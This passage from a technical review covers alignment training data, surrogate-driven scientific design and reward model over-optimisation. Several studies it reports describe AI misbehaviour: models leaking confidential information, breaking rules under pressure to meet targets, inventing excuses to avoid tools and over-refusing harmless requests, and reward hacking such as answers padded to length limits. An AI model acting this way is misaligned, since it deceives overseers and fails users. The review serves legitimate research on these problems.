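Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on single-turn advice chats with no tool calls. Its behaviour improved on two sets of agent tests, one with a threat to its autonomy and another with pressure to break rules to meet a target. Training on documents alone helped on most but not all tests, and the team spent many weeks getting the documents to work. The team also found that the critique and rewriting stage was the most important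 to get right, and recommends that developers with small budgets save their best model for it.

The team found that chat-only data can produce misleading scores. Some of their models became worse at using tools and made up reasons not to use them, which a safety test can count as a refusal. Mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent this.

The same problem complicates a promising result in *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026). Small add-on sets of weights, trained on about 18,000 advice chats and stories, almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in agent tests on a 4-billion-parameter model. The main method subtracted the effect of matching documents about careful work, which helps to separate the values from the style of synthetic text. But the model also became worse at calling tools, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points,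 so some of the reduction in leaks may come from the model doing less.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives the clearest negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about AIs that chose the aligned action. These documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini to write them. The researchers trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks.

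On agent tests, the three models scored about the same on average. On chat tests, both kinds of document generally helped or made no difference, and the documents about misaligned AIs often worked as well as those about aligned ones. This does not fit well with the idea that the model simply imitates the characters it reads about. Both kinds may instead have made questions of alignment more prominent to the model, as the OpenAI researchers suggest.

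Both companies used more than 300 million tokens, so the amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic's documents worked better. But OpenAI's documents were built around specific choices by fictional AIs, while Anthropic's also explained Claude's constitution at length. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. So documents may work mainly by strengthening later safety training.

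Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how much the later data can matter. They wrote 190 million tokens about fictional AI dispatchers who assign jobs by a set of fairness rules instead of by price. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When fairness and price later conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest choice over the fair one, the model followed the rules only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the rules about as often as before.

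The documents also only partly made up for rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. When the examples covered five of seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues studied a simple fictional task, not a working agent, and their documents may be worse than a large company's. Still, the results suggest that a developer needs at least some examples of each important behaviour, and that a few bad examples can undo the effect of many documents.

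Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found that training on synthetic agent trajectories can cause harm, even though they match the format in which the model will work. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information after training on each set of about 1,000 examples.

| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with some harmful actions | 24.9% |
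| The same trajectories with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Trajectories written as harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Trajectories written as harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. The remaining steps seem to have retained something from the instructions used to generate them, though Dixit couldn't identify what. Harmless trajectories also raised the rate, and those written by Gemini raised it about half as much as the harmful ones did. The trajectories contained tool calls but no reasoning, and the leak test used a single scenario, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But like Anthropic's first 10,000 transcripts, these trajectories show that selecting examples in which the agent's actions look acceptable is not enough to make good training data.

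## Scientific simulation and experiment

Anyone can judge a written conversation by reading it, which is part of why text is a cheap substitute for an agent's rollout. A model can write a new protein just as quickly, as a string of letters for its amino acids, but reading the string doesn't show whether the protein will work. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering* notes that even the best protein models often assign high confidence to sequences that don't fold in experiments. To find out whether a protein works, somebody has to make and test it, or run a long simulation.

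Testing the sample is the slow step here, unlike in video, where most of the compute goes into producing it. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. Each of the three cycles of design and testing took about 10 days at the bench, a pace that allows about 36 cycles a year.

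In other projects, the model replaces the simulator. A weather emulator takes a map of the atmosphere, predicts the map six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. If each step adds an error of 1% and enlarges the existing error by a tenth, the total error is about 16% after 10 steps and 57% after 20. As with the kart, a model trained on single steps from recorded weather never gets its own slightly wrong maps as input. Developers can instead have it forecast several steps during training and compare the result with the recorded weather. Because that record already exists, these rollouts take only some extra computing. For a system with no record, such as the airflow around a new wing, the developer has to run the original simulator.

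### The surrogate loop

To design something new, researchers usually train a surrogate, a cheap learned predictor of what the expensive test would return. They then repeat four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all past results.
2. Search for designs that it scores highly.
3. Test a few of those designs in the laboratory or the full simulation.
4. Add the results to the data and return to step 1.

Some projects stop after the search because testing is too expensive or slow. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (2024) warns that the "optima" found this way can score badly on the real test. The made-up example below shows why. Four enzyme variants await testing, and the surrogate predicts the activity of each, with a standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

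| Variant | Predicted activity | Uncertainty | True activity | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 4 | 80 | −5 |
| B | 76 | 3 | 74 | 2 |
| C | 67 | 4 | 70 | −3 |
| D | 83 | 20 | 52 | 31 |

The search picks D, the worst of the four, because the surrogate overestimates its score the most. The surrogate is within five points on the other three, so it would look fairly good in an ordinary accuracy test.

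A larger search makes the problem worse. If every design has a true activity of 50 and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs will have a predicted activity of about 66 on average, and the highest-scoring of a million about 74, an increase due entirely to larger errors.

### Three ways to limit the damage

**An uncertainty penalty** ranks designs by

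μ(x) − k σ(x),

where μ is the predicted result for design x, σ is its uncertainty, and k sets how cautious to be. With k = 1, the scores are 71 for A, 73 for B, and 63 for both C and D. The developer would choose B, whose true activity is 74. This works only if the surrogate's uncertainty is realistic, and a surrogate can be confidently wrong about designs unlike its data.

**A conservative objective** changes how the surrogate trains, so it doesn't need an estimate of uncertainty. The method in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) aims to avoid overestimating designs just outside the stored data. In simplified form, training minimises

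(prediction error on stored designs) + α × (average prediction for designs that the search finds − average prediction for stored designs).

The second term lowers the score of any design that looks good only because the search has moved away from the data. But it also lowers the scores of good designs that are unfamiliar, and a large α keeps the search close to what is already known. Even so, *ROMO* (2023) notes that such methods can find designs better than any in the stored data when the search starts from the best designs in that data.

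**Multi-fidelity methods** combine many cheap, approximate tests with a few accurate ones. A common model of the relationship is

accurate result(x) = ρ × cheap result(x) + δ(x),

where ρ is a scaling factor and δ is a correction that the surrogate learns from designs with both results. One example in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) is the design of tiny structures that control light, which researchers simulated on both a coarse and a fine grid. The benefit depends on how closely the two tests agree. In the simplest statistical model, a cheap test with a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance in the accurate result, but one with a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

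A developer who can afford some tests should also treat uncertainty differently when deciding what to test. A common rule is expected improvement, which is the average of

max(y − best result so far, 0)

over the range of results y that the surrogate considers possible. If the best variant tested so far has an activity of 72, the expected improvement is about 15 for D, 4.1 for B and 3.5 for A. The laboratory therefore tests D first and measures 52. If the other predictions don't change, it then tests B and measures 74, and finally tests A and measures 80. Caution would have led to B without any tests, and three tests lead to A, the best of the four.

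### Which designs to test, and when

In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) measured how much the choice and timing of tests matter. They built 20 artificial design problems, each with a known best answer. For each problem, a language model proposed designs for 200 rounds, guided by a surrogate that started with 1,000 known results. The table shows how far the best design found fell short of the best possible one, as a share of the typical range of results.

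| Accurate tests | Rule for choosing designs | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 14.3% |
| 32, all before the search | Expected improvement | 9.8% |
| 32, spread through the search | Expected improvement | 5.5% |
| 200, one per round | The language model's current choice | 7.6% |
| 200, one per round | Expected improvement | 2.8% |

Spreading the same 32 tests through the search cut the shortfall by 44%, probably because the search reaches new designs, and tests done beforehand can't correct errors that matter only for those designs. The robot world models had the same problem until they trained on attempts by the improved policy. The finding that 32 well-chosen tests beat 200 of the language model's own choices is less certain, because it is based on only 20 problems.

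In a separate experiment without a language model, Feng and colleagues compared rules for choosing 32 tests. Testing random designs, or those with the widest uncertainty, improved the surrogate's average accuracy the most but reduced the shortfall by only 5 or 6 percentage points. Expected improvement reduced it by 41 points with almost no change in average accuracy. A surrogate's accuracy on a random sample of designs is therefore a poor guide to how well a search using it will perform.

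Feng and colleagues also tried the method on searches for stable crystals. With 32 accurate tests during a 300-round search, one language model proposed 82% as many stable new crystals as it did with 300 tests. But the researchers counted those crystals by testing every proposal afterwards, and they left these extra tests out of the budget. A laboratory would have to run them too to learn which proposals were stable. The "accurate" test was also a learned model, though stronger than the surrogate.

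### Updating the generator

In those experiments, new results changed the surrogate but not the model that proposed the designs. Researchers can also train that model, the way developers train a video model on scored clips.

The number of simulations needed depends on the task. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) rewarded a language model when its final answer was within 5% of a value recorded from a simulator. The developer can therefore run a simulation once and check any number of attempts against the result. One weakness is that a model can sometimes reach the right number by treating two moving objects as one. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) had a model design machines for a physics game, so every new design needed its own simulation. The team first fine-tuned the model on 9,982 synthetic examples that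 had passed checks, to give it a reasonable starting point, and then trained it with GRPO.

**Crystals.** The standard way to calculate a crystal's properties is density functional theory (DFT), a simulation of its electrons. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (April 2025) described DFT as too computationally demanding to use directly as a reward, and used learned predictors instead. By November, *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had made DFT practical as a reward by running very few calculations per round.

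In each round, the crystal generator MatterGen produces a batch of structures. A learned predictor of the forces between atoms adjusts each structure, and a filter removes those that are unstable, repeated or already known. DFT then scores 16 of the remaining structures. The best of these and high-scoring crystals from earlier rounds update the generator, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

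The table compares 100 such rounds with MatterGen's usual method, which fine-tunes the generator on stored DFT results so that users can request a property. One task was to reach a band gap of 3.0 electronvolts, which matters for light-emitting devices, and the other was to produce strong magnets.

| | Stored results | Fresh results |
|---|---|---|
| DFT calculations for training, band gap | 42,000 | 1,600 |
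| DFT calculations for training, magnets | 605,000 | 1,600 |
| Suitable crystals in 250 further calculations, band gap | 11 | 43 |
| Suitable crystals in 250 further calculations, magnets | 23 | 27 |

Fresh results clearly did better for the band gap, but the difference for magnets is too small to mean much. The training methods also differ, so the source of the data can't explain the whole difference in performance. Using fresh results also took fewer calculations, but a developer with many targets would save less. The model trained on 42,000 stored results can be used for any band gap, while the model trained on fresh results would need another 1,600 calculations for each new target, so after about 26 targets the stored results would have taken fewer calculations.

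**Proteins.** In *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment*, Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) updated a protein language model with 1.4 billion parameters over four rounds. In each round, the model proposed 96 variants of a protein, and the team looked up their activity in published data that covered nearly every possible variant. This required no new laboratory work, so they could repeat each four-round campaign ten times.

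Pairing the 384 measurements from four rounds with one another gives 73,536 preference pairs, which gets more training data out of expensive tests. The training method, energy rank alignment (ERA), uses the size of each difference as well as the order. DPO uses only the order, so it treats a variant that is 1% better the same as one that is ten times better.

The table shows the share of campaigns that found the best possible variant. Every campaign used 384 measurements for training and 96 for the final selection. The first two result columns show methods that train a simple predictor to choose variants instead of updating a generator.

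| Protein | Predictor, one round | Predictor, four rounds | DPO, four rounds | ERA, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 60% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| GB1 | 6% | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| ParD2 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| ParD3 | 12% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| TrpB4 | 2% | 46% | 0% | 30% |

Splitting the same number of tests into four rounds made a large difference for ParD3 and TrpB4 and almost none for DHFR and ParD2. The two predictor methods aren't identical, so some of the difference may come from the methods rather than the number of rounds. TrpB4 has the most rugged relationship between sequence and activity, with many variants that are better than all their neighbours but far from the best. One batch is therefore unlikely to contain enough information about the region around the best variant.

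The DPO results also show that several rounds don't help if the generator stops producing varied outputs. In nine of ten TrpB4 campaigns, the DPO generator settled on the same inferior variant. ERA avoided this collapse, but it found the best TrpB4 variant in only three of ten campaigns, so it isn't clearly better than a simple predictor there.

A single round can be enough when the first batch is well chosen. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* describes training a predictor on one round of 100 to 200 variants and using it to combine several mutations at once. In one case, this made an antibody bind 2.7 times as strongly. But work on another protein started from a scan of more than 11,000 variants, so its "single round" followed extensive earlier testing. Some laboratory methods can measure this many variants at once, and *Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness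 Data Collection* describes DPO on more than 100,000 measured sequences. The case for using stored data is much stronger where a large batch costs little more than a small one.

He, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Functional protein design and enhancement with ontology reinforcement iteration*, also alternated between generating proteins, measuring them in the laboratory and updating the model with the results. This produced a lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls, with 100 times the activity of a natural one. That comparison shows that the whole method worked, but not how much the new measurements helped beyond training on stored ones.

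### A laboratory run by a language model

A model can also use new results without any change to its weights. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which a mixture of DNA, cell contents and chemicals produces a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

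Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, or about 4,900 mixtures per round. (OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.) The best mixture produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, at $698.

At the published recipe's price of $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for a 20-microlitre reaction cost about 3.4 cents. If every well on all 480 plates cost that much, the total would be about $6,200, excluding the robots, the staff and GPT-5. A single reaction therefore costs much less than one of the MiniMax-H3 videos, but a round took about a month, which favours large batches.

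The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback. After the third round, people changed the DNA and improved the preparation of the cell contents. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Smith and colleagues credit all these changes together for the jump in performance that followed. To isolate the value of new results, researchers would have to give the same model the same tools but only the first round's data.

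### Valid, useful and safe designs

Alignment in this field begins with getting models to produce valid outputs, such as stable crystals, proteins that fold, and experiments that the equipment can carry out. Smith and colleagues used software to check every plate design against the laboratory's limits before the robots started. Such checks are quick and reliable, but a mixture can pass them and still be useless or dangerous.

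Establishing that an output is useful requires the expensive test, but even studies that collect fresh results often use surrogates for part of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues calculated magnetism with DFT, but used learned models to assess whether their crystals were stable and could be made. The stability reward in Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, also comes from a learned model. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Antibody Design* says that computer filters can improve the pool of candidates, but that laboratory tests remain necessary to confirm that an antibody binds as predicted.

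The score may not measure safety at all. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a search for denser energetic materials, the class that includes explosives and propellants. Over four rounds, researchers retrained their predictors on a total of 500 DFT calculations, and the search found a molecule with a density of 2.014 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with a maximum of 1.963 in the original data. Density doesn't measure how easily a material goes off by accident, so better feedback on density doesn't make the design safer to handle.

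When developers check for harm, they often have to start with a prediction. *Artificial intelligence catalyzes antimicrobial peptide design* describes a process that filters generated peptides (short proteins) by predicted activity and biological criteria before any laboratory test. Peptides that damage bacterial membranes can also damage human cells. Suppose a toxicity filter passes 5% of toxic peptides and 95% of harmless ones.

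| Candidates | Toxic peptides passed | Harmless peptides passed | Toxic share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 20% are toxic | 100 | 7,600 | 1.3% |
| 10,000, of which 80% are toxic | 400 | 1,900 | 17.4% |

A search for stronger peptides could move the candidates from the first row towards the second. The filter would then let through many more toxic designs, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Its accuracy would probably fall, because the new designs would resemble its training data less.

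The surrogate loop corrects predictions only for the properties that the laboratory measures. If each round measures activity but not toxicity, the loop updates the activity predictor on the new designs while the toxicity predictor becomes outdated. This is an inference from how the loop works, since none of these studies measured it. A developer could reduce the risk by testing a few designs from every round for toxicity, including some that the filter rejected, instead of waiting until the end.

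Misuse is harder to test, because nobody should make a suspected weapon to find out whether a model's design works. OpenAI says GPT-5's laboratory results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Screening individual designs has to rely on predictors, lists of known dangerous sequences and expert judgement, all of which are likely to be least reliable for designs unlike anything already known.

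## Optimising against an imperfect reward

A toxicity predictor becomes less reliable as a search moves towards unfamiliar designs. Reward models that score text and video have the same weakness. In ordinary RLHF, the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays the same.

### How a judge goes out of date

Suppose people's rating of an answer depends only on its length, with

quality = 4x − x²,

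where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 200 words and then falls. The starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and the developers use them to fit a judge that can only learn a straight line. The best line rises by 2 points per hundred words, so training makes the answers longer. At 300 words, quality is back to its level at 100 words, but the judge's score has risen by 4 points.

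Fresh rollouts don't correct this. If the current model writes a thousand new answers of about 300 words, the judge still scores the longer ones higher, so the update is based on a precise estimate of the wrong direction. More ratings of the short answers don't help either, because the best-fitting line through them has the same slope. The developers need people to rate the new answers, because around 300 words the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per hundred words.

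A fresh sample is a new output from the current model, while a fresh label is a new judgement of that output by a person, a laboratory test or another trusted source. A score from the old judge does not count as a fresh label.

Real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line, but they can still learn rules that work only on outputs like those they were trained on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the problem can persist even with unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits those outputs is generally not the one that best fits the current model's outputs.

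### Over-optimisation in RLHF and DPO

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage optimising against a fixed reward model can do. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then trained language models against the smaller reward models with PPO and scored the results with the large one.

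PPO kept generating fresh rollouts, but the true score rose and then fell as training continued to raise the judge's score. The true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constants α and β depend on the judge, and this β is not the penalty strength in RLHF. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, all of the improvement has gone.

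Larger judges and more labels both helped. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

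DPO has no separate judge, but it has a similar problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human ones. As the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakened, the models moved further from it, and their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models peaked within the first quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to this decline.

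This happens because, as in the contract example, the loss on stored pairs barely constrains the probability of other outputs. Rafailov and colleagues also found little or no relationship between how accurately a DPO model ranked stored pairs and how good its summaries were. A developer who monitors only that accuracy could therefore miss the decline.

More recent work relates the useful amount of training to the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

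√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K reaches the limit set by log M, moving further doesn't help. Doubling that limit means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and raises the achievable score by only about 41%. One large set of labels is therefore an expensive way to support a long training run.

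The damage varies widely between tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose answers grew until they reached the length limit. In the second half of training, its measured reward averaged 1.02 and its true reward averaged 0.03. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by contrast, a fixed judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This is good evidence that a fixed judge can remain reliable, but the run was short and each question had an answer key, which makes judging easier than it is for video quality.

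### Refreshing the judge

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of fresh labels. If the developer divides the same distance d into k equal stages and retrains the judge on new labels before each one, the true score increases by

β d ln k.

A second stage adds 0.69βd, while a fourth adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people, and a much smaller judge trained on the labels. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but most methods gained less after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

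Training the judge on labels from every round worked much better than training it on the latest labels alone. It was also safer to restart the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round, much as Physical Intelligence did with its robot. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The experiments used small models and simulated labels, so the best number of rounds may differ with a large model and real people.

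Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit without new labels. They retrain the judge on the stored pairs, weighting each pair with the kind of probability ratio that corrects for stale rollouts,

[π(y⁺) π(y⁻)] / [π₁(y⁺) π₁(y⁻)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ the starting one. On summarisation and chat, this led to better policies than ordinary PPO or DPO.

In the length example, reweighting would favour the stored answers near 150 words and lower the slope from 2 to about 1. It couldn't show that quality falls after 200 words, because no stored answer is that long. Other methods have the same limit. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the judge to the current policy's responses, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the judge access to the policy's internal states. Both can help a judge apply what it has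 learned to new outputs, but neither collects human judgements of those outputs.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A developer can try to keep the policy among outputs that the judge can assess, instead of updating the judge. The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to do this. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of ln(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, so the order of the distributions matters. Reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, and forward KL averages over the reference data. The made-up example below compares two policies with the same reference.

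| | Reference | Narrow policy | Garish policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Outdoor scenes | 49% | 1% | 40% |
| Garish clips | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1.57 | 0.18 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the narrow policy because that policy almost never produces outdoor scenes, which make up half the data. Reverse KL penalises the garish policy more than forward KL does, but it protects against garish clips only if the reference model gives them a low probability. If the reference model wrongly gave them the same 20% as the policy, they would add nothing to the penalty.

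### DDRL

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that this kind of error causes reward hacking in video generators. Their team, from NVIDIA, Stanford and Tsinghua, first posted the work in December 2025. The usual objective is the one from RLHF, divided by β:

(average of r/β over the policy's videos) − KL(policy ‖ reference model),

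where r is the reward. This is reverse KL. To calculate it, the system runs both models on the partly denoised clips that the policy produces and compares their predictions. As the policy drifts, these clips become unlike anything the reference model trained on, and its predictions become a poor guide to what is normal. When the researchers used a much stronger penalty, the divergence levelled off, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos.

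Their method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), instead maximises

(average of λ((r − Z)/β) over the policy's videos) − (diffusion loss on fixed data),

where λ(u) = −e^(−u) and Z is a kind of average reward. The diffusion loss is the ordinary denoising error, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the data to the policy. The data can be real footage or clips that the original model generated in advance. The ideal policy gives each video a probability proportional to its probability in the data times e^(r/β), so it has the same form as the ideal policy in RLHF.

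DDRL still needs fresh rollouts, because the first term rewards videos generated by the current policy. The stored clips don't need ratings, because they only serve to keep the model producing normal video.

In the actual training code, Ye and colleagues leave out λ and use GRPO advantages, which weakens the theoretical guarantee. Under the exact objective, the ideal policy never produces a kind of clip that is absent from the data. Without λ, it can. Suppose a flawed kind of clip never appears in the data but scores higher than everything else by a fixed amount a, measured in units of β. If the policy makes such clips with probability p, it maximises

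p × a + ln(1 − p),

which gives p = 1 − 1/a when a is above 1. With a = 2, half of its clips are flawed. GRPO rescales rewards during training, so this isn't a prediction for a real run, but it shows that the data anchor can't be relied on to block every high-scoring flaw.

### What people preferred

Ye and colleagues post-trained versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video generator with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. They compared DDRL with two on-policy methods, DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and FlowGRPO, which uses reverse KL. After 256 training iterations, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO had both raised the reward, but people preferred the original model's videos to theirs. DanceGRPO produced garish, over-stylised clips, and FlowGRPO produced blurry, jittery ones.

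For the main comparison, the researchers stopped every method at 128 iterations to limit this damage. They also used more than 15% of their compute to find good settings for the two older methods. The table gives DDRL's lead in blind votes, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. VideoAlign and VBench are the automatic evaluators that supplied the reward.

| Model, task and judge | Lead over original | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over FlowGRPO |
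|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text to video, VideoAlign | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, image to video, VideoAlign | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, text to video, VBench | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, image to video, VBench | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, text to video, VideoAlign | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, image to video, VideoAlign | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, text to video, VBench | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B, image to video, VBench | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

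In the first row, DanceGRPO had the highest reward, at 0.715, compared with 0.604 for DDRL and 0.408 for the original. But its score for matching the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50, a drop that an average reward can hide, while DDRL's rose to 1.76.

DDRL led in all 24 comparisons. If the roughly 9,600 votes were evenly spread, each comparison had about 400, which gives a standard error of roughly four points. The smaller leads could therefore be due to chance, though it is harder to explain by chance why DDRL led every time. About half of the 15 voters had co-written the paper. They didn't know which method had made each clip, but they may have recognised DanceGRPO's style.

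Stopping early seems to have helped the older methods a great deal. DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the original model did in seven of the eight rows, so it had probably improved on the original model at 128 iterations. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that early stopping can prevent much of the damage. The preference for the original model applies to the longer runs.

It is less certain that the direction of the KL penalty explains DDRL's advantage, because FlowGRPO used 10 denoising steps in training, compared with DDRL's 20, and only DDRL trained on real footage in the video experiments. Better training examples can't explain the results of an image experiment on rendering text correctly, because its anchor data came from the original model. DDRL raised the accuracy score from 0.566 to 0.823 in that experiment. DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO both reached about 0.85, but voters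 preferred DDRL's images to theirs by 53 and 22 points respectively.

The whole DDRL project took over a million GPU-hours on H100s, or about $2.7 million at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour. That is about 50 times as many GPU-hours as the MiniMax-H3 run, although the DDRL figure covers many runs and the chips differ. DDRL doesn't reduce the number of rollouts, but it doesn't have to keep a reference model in memory. NVIDIA used it for the released Cosmos2.5 models.

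*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines fresh rollouts with an anchor to real footage, and keeps retraining the judge to distinguish real motion from motion generated by the current model. The retraining needs no human labels because it counts all real clips as good and all generated ones as bad. This keeps the judge up to date on motion, but it can't learn from these labels that a realistic clip is harmful or ignores the prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes GARDO, which penalises outputs when the judge's score is uncertain, much like the uncertainty penalty for surrogates.

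### Pessimism's Paradox

Stored data can keep a policy away from unreliable rewards, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that very cautious offline training can make later online training less safe. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, the setting that holds the policy close to its reference. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters, also trained on UltraFeedback, supplied the reward, and the share of correct answers served as the true reward.

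They measured reward hacking with the "Goodhart gap",

(measured reward now / its size at the start) − (true reward now / its size at the start).

They then added up the gap over the run, counting it only when it was positive.

| β in offline training | Total positive gap |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

The ranking is weak evidence. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance (p < 0.05) is too strong. The measure is also unstable when a reward starts near zero. If the measured reward rises from 0.01 to 0.51, the first term is 51, however small the change is in practice. For the lowest β, the gap was negative for most of the training and fell to about −3 million at one point, but the total excludes those periods.

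The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's outputs less varied and so easier to push towards outputs that the reward models misjudge. But entropy, their measure of variety, was 0.81 to 0.82 for all three versions, and it rises with β in the derivation in their appendix. They also used β to set the strength of the online penalty, so changing it affected both stages of training at once. They acknowledge the need for a study with more values of β and other models.

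Even if the result holds up, it doesn't conflict with DDRL, because the two methods use off-policy data differently. Sahoo and colleagues used stored pairs to shape the policy before online training began. They then applied a penalty to the policy's own samples, the type of penalty Ye and colleagues blame for reward hacking. DDRL uses trusted data in every online update. A fair test would start several policies from different offline values of β, keep the online penalty the same, and repeat the runs with a loss on trusted data.

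### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples, old judge | Stored outputs don't contain the current model's mistakes | The judge gives those mistakes high scores |
| Fresh labels on current outputs | The judge is wrong about what the model now produces | The judge becomes outdated again, or people miss the mistake too |
| Anchor to trusted data | The policy drifts towards outputs that the judge can't assess | The judge is still wrong, and the anchor may hold back useful changes |

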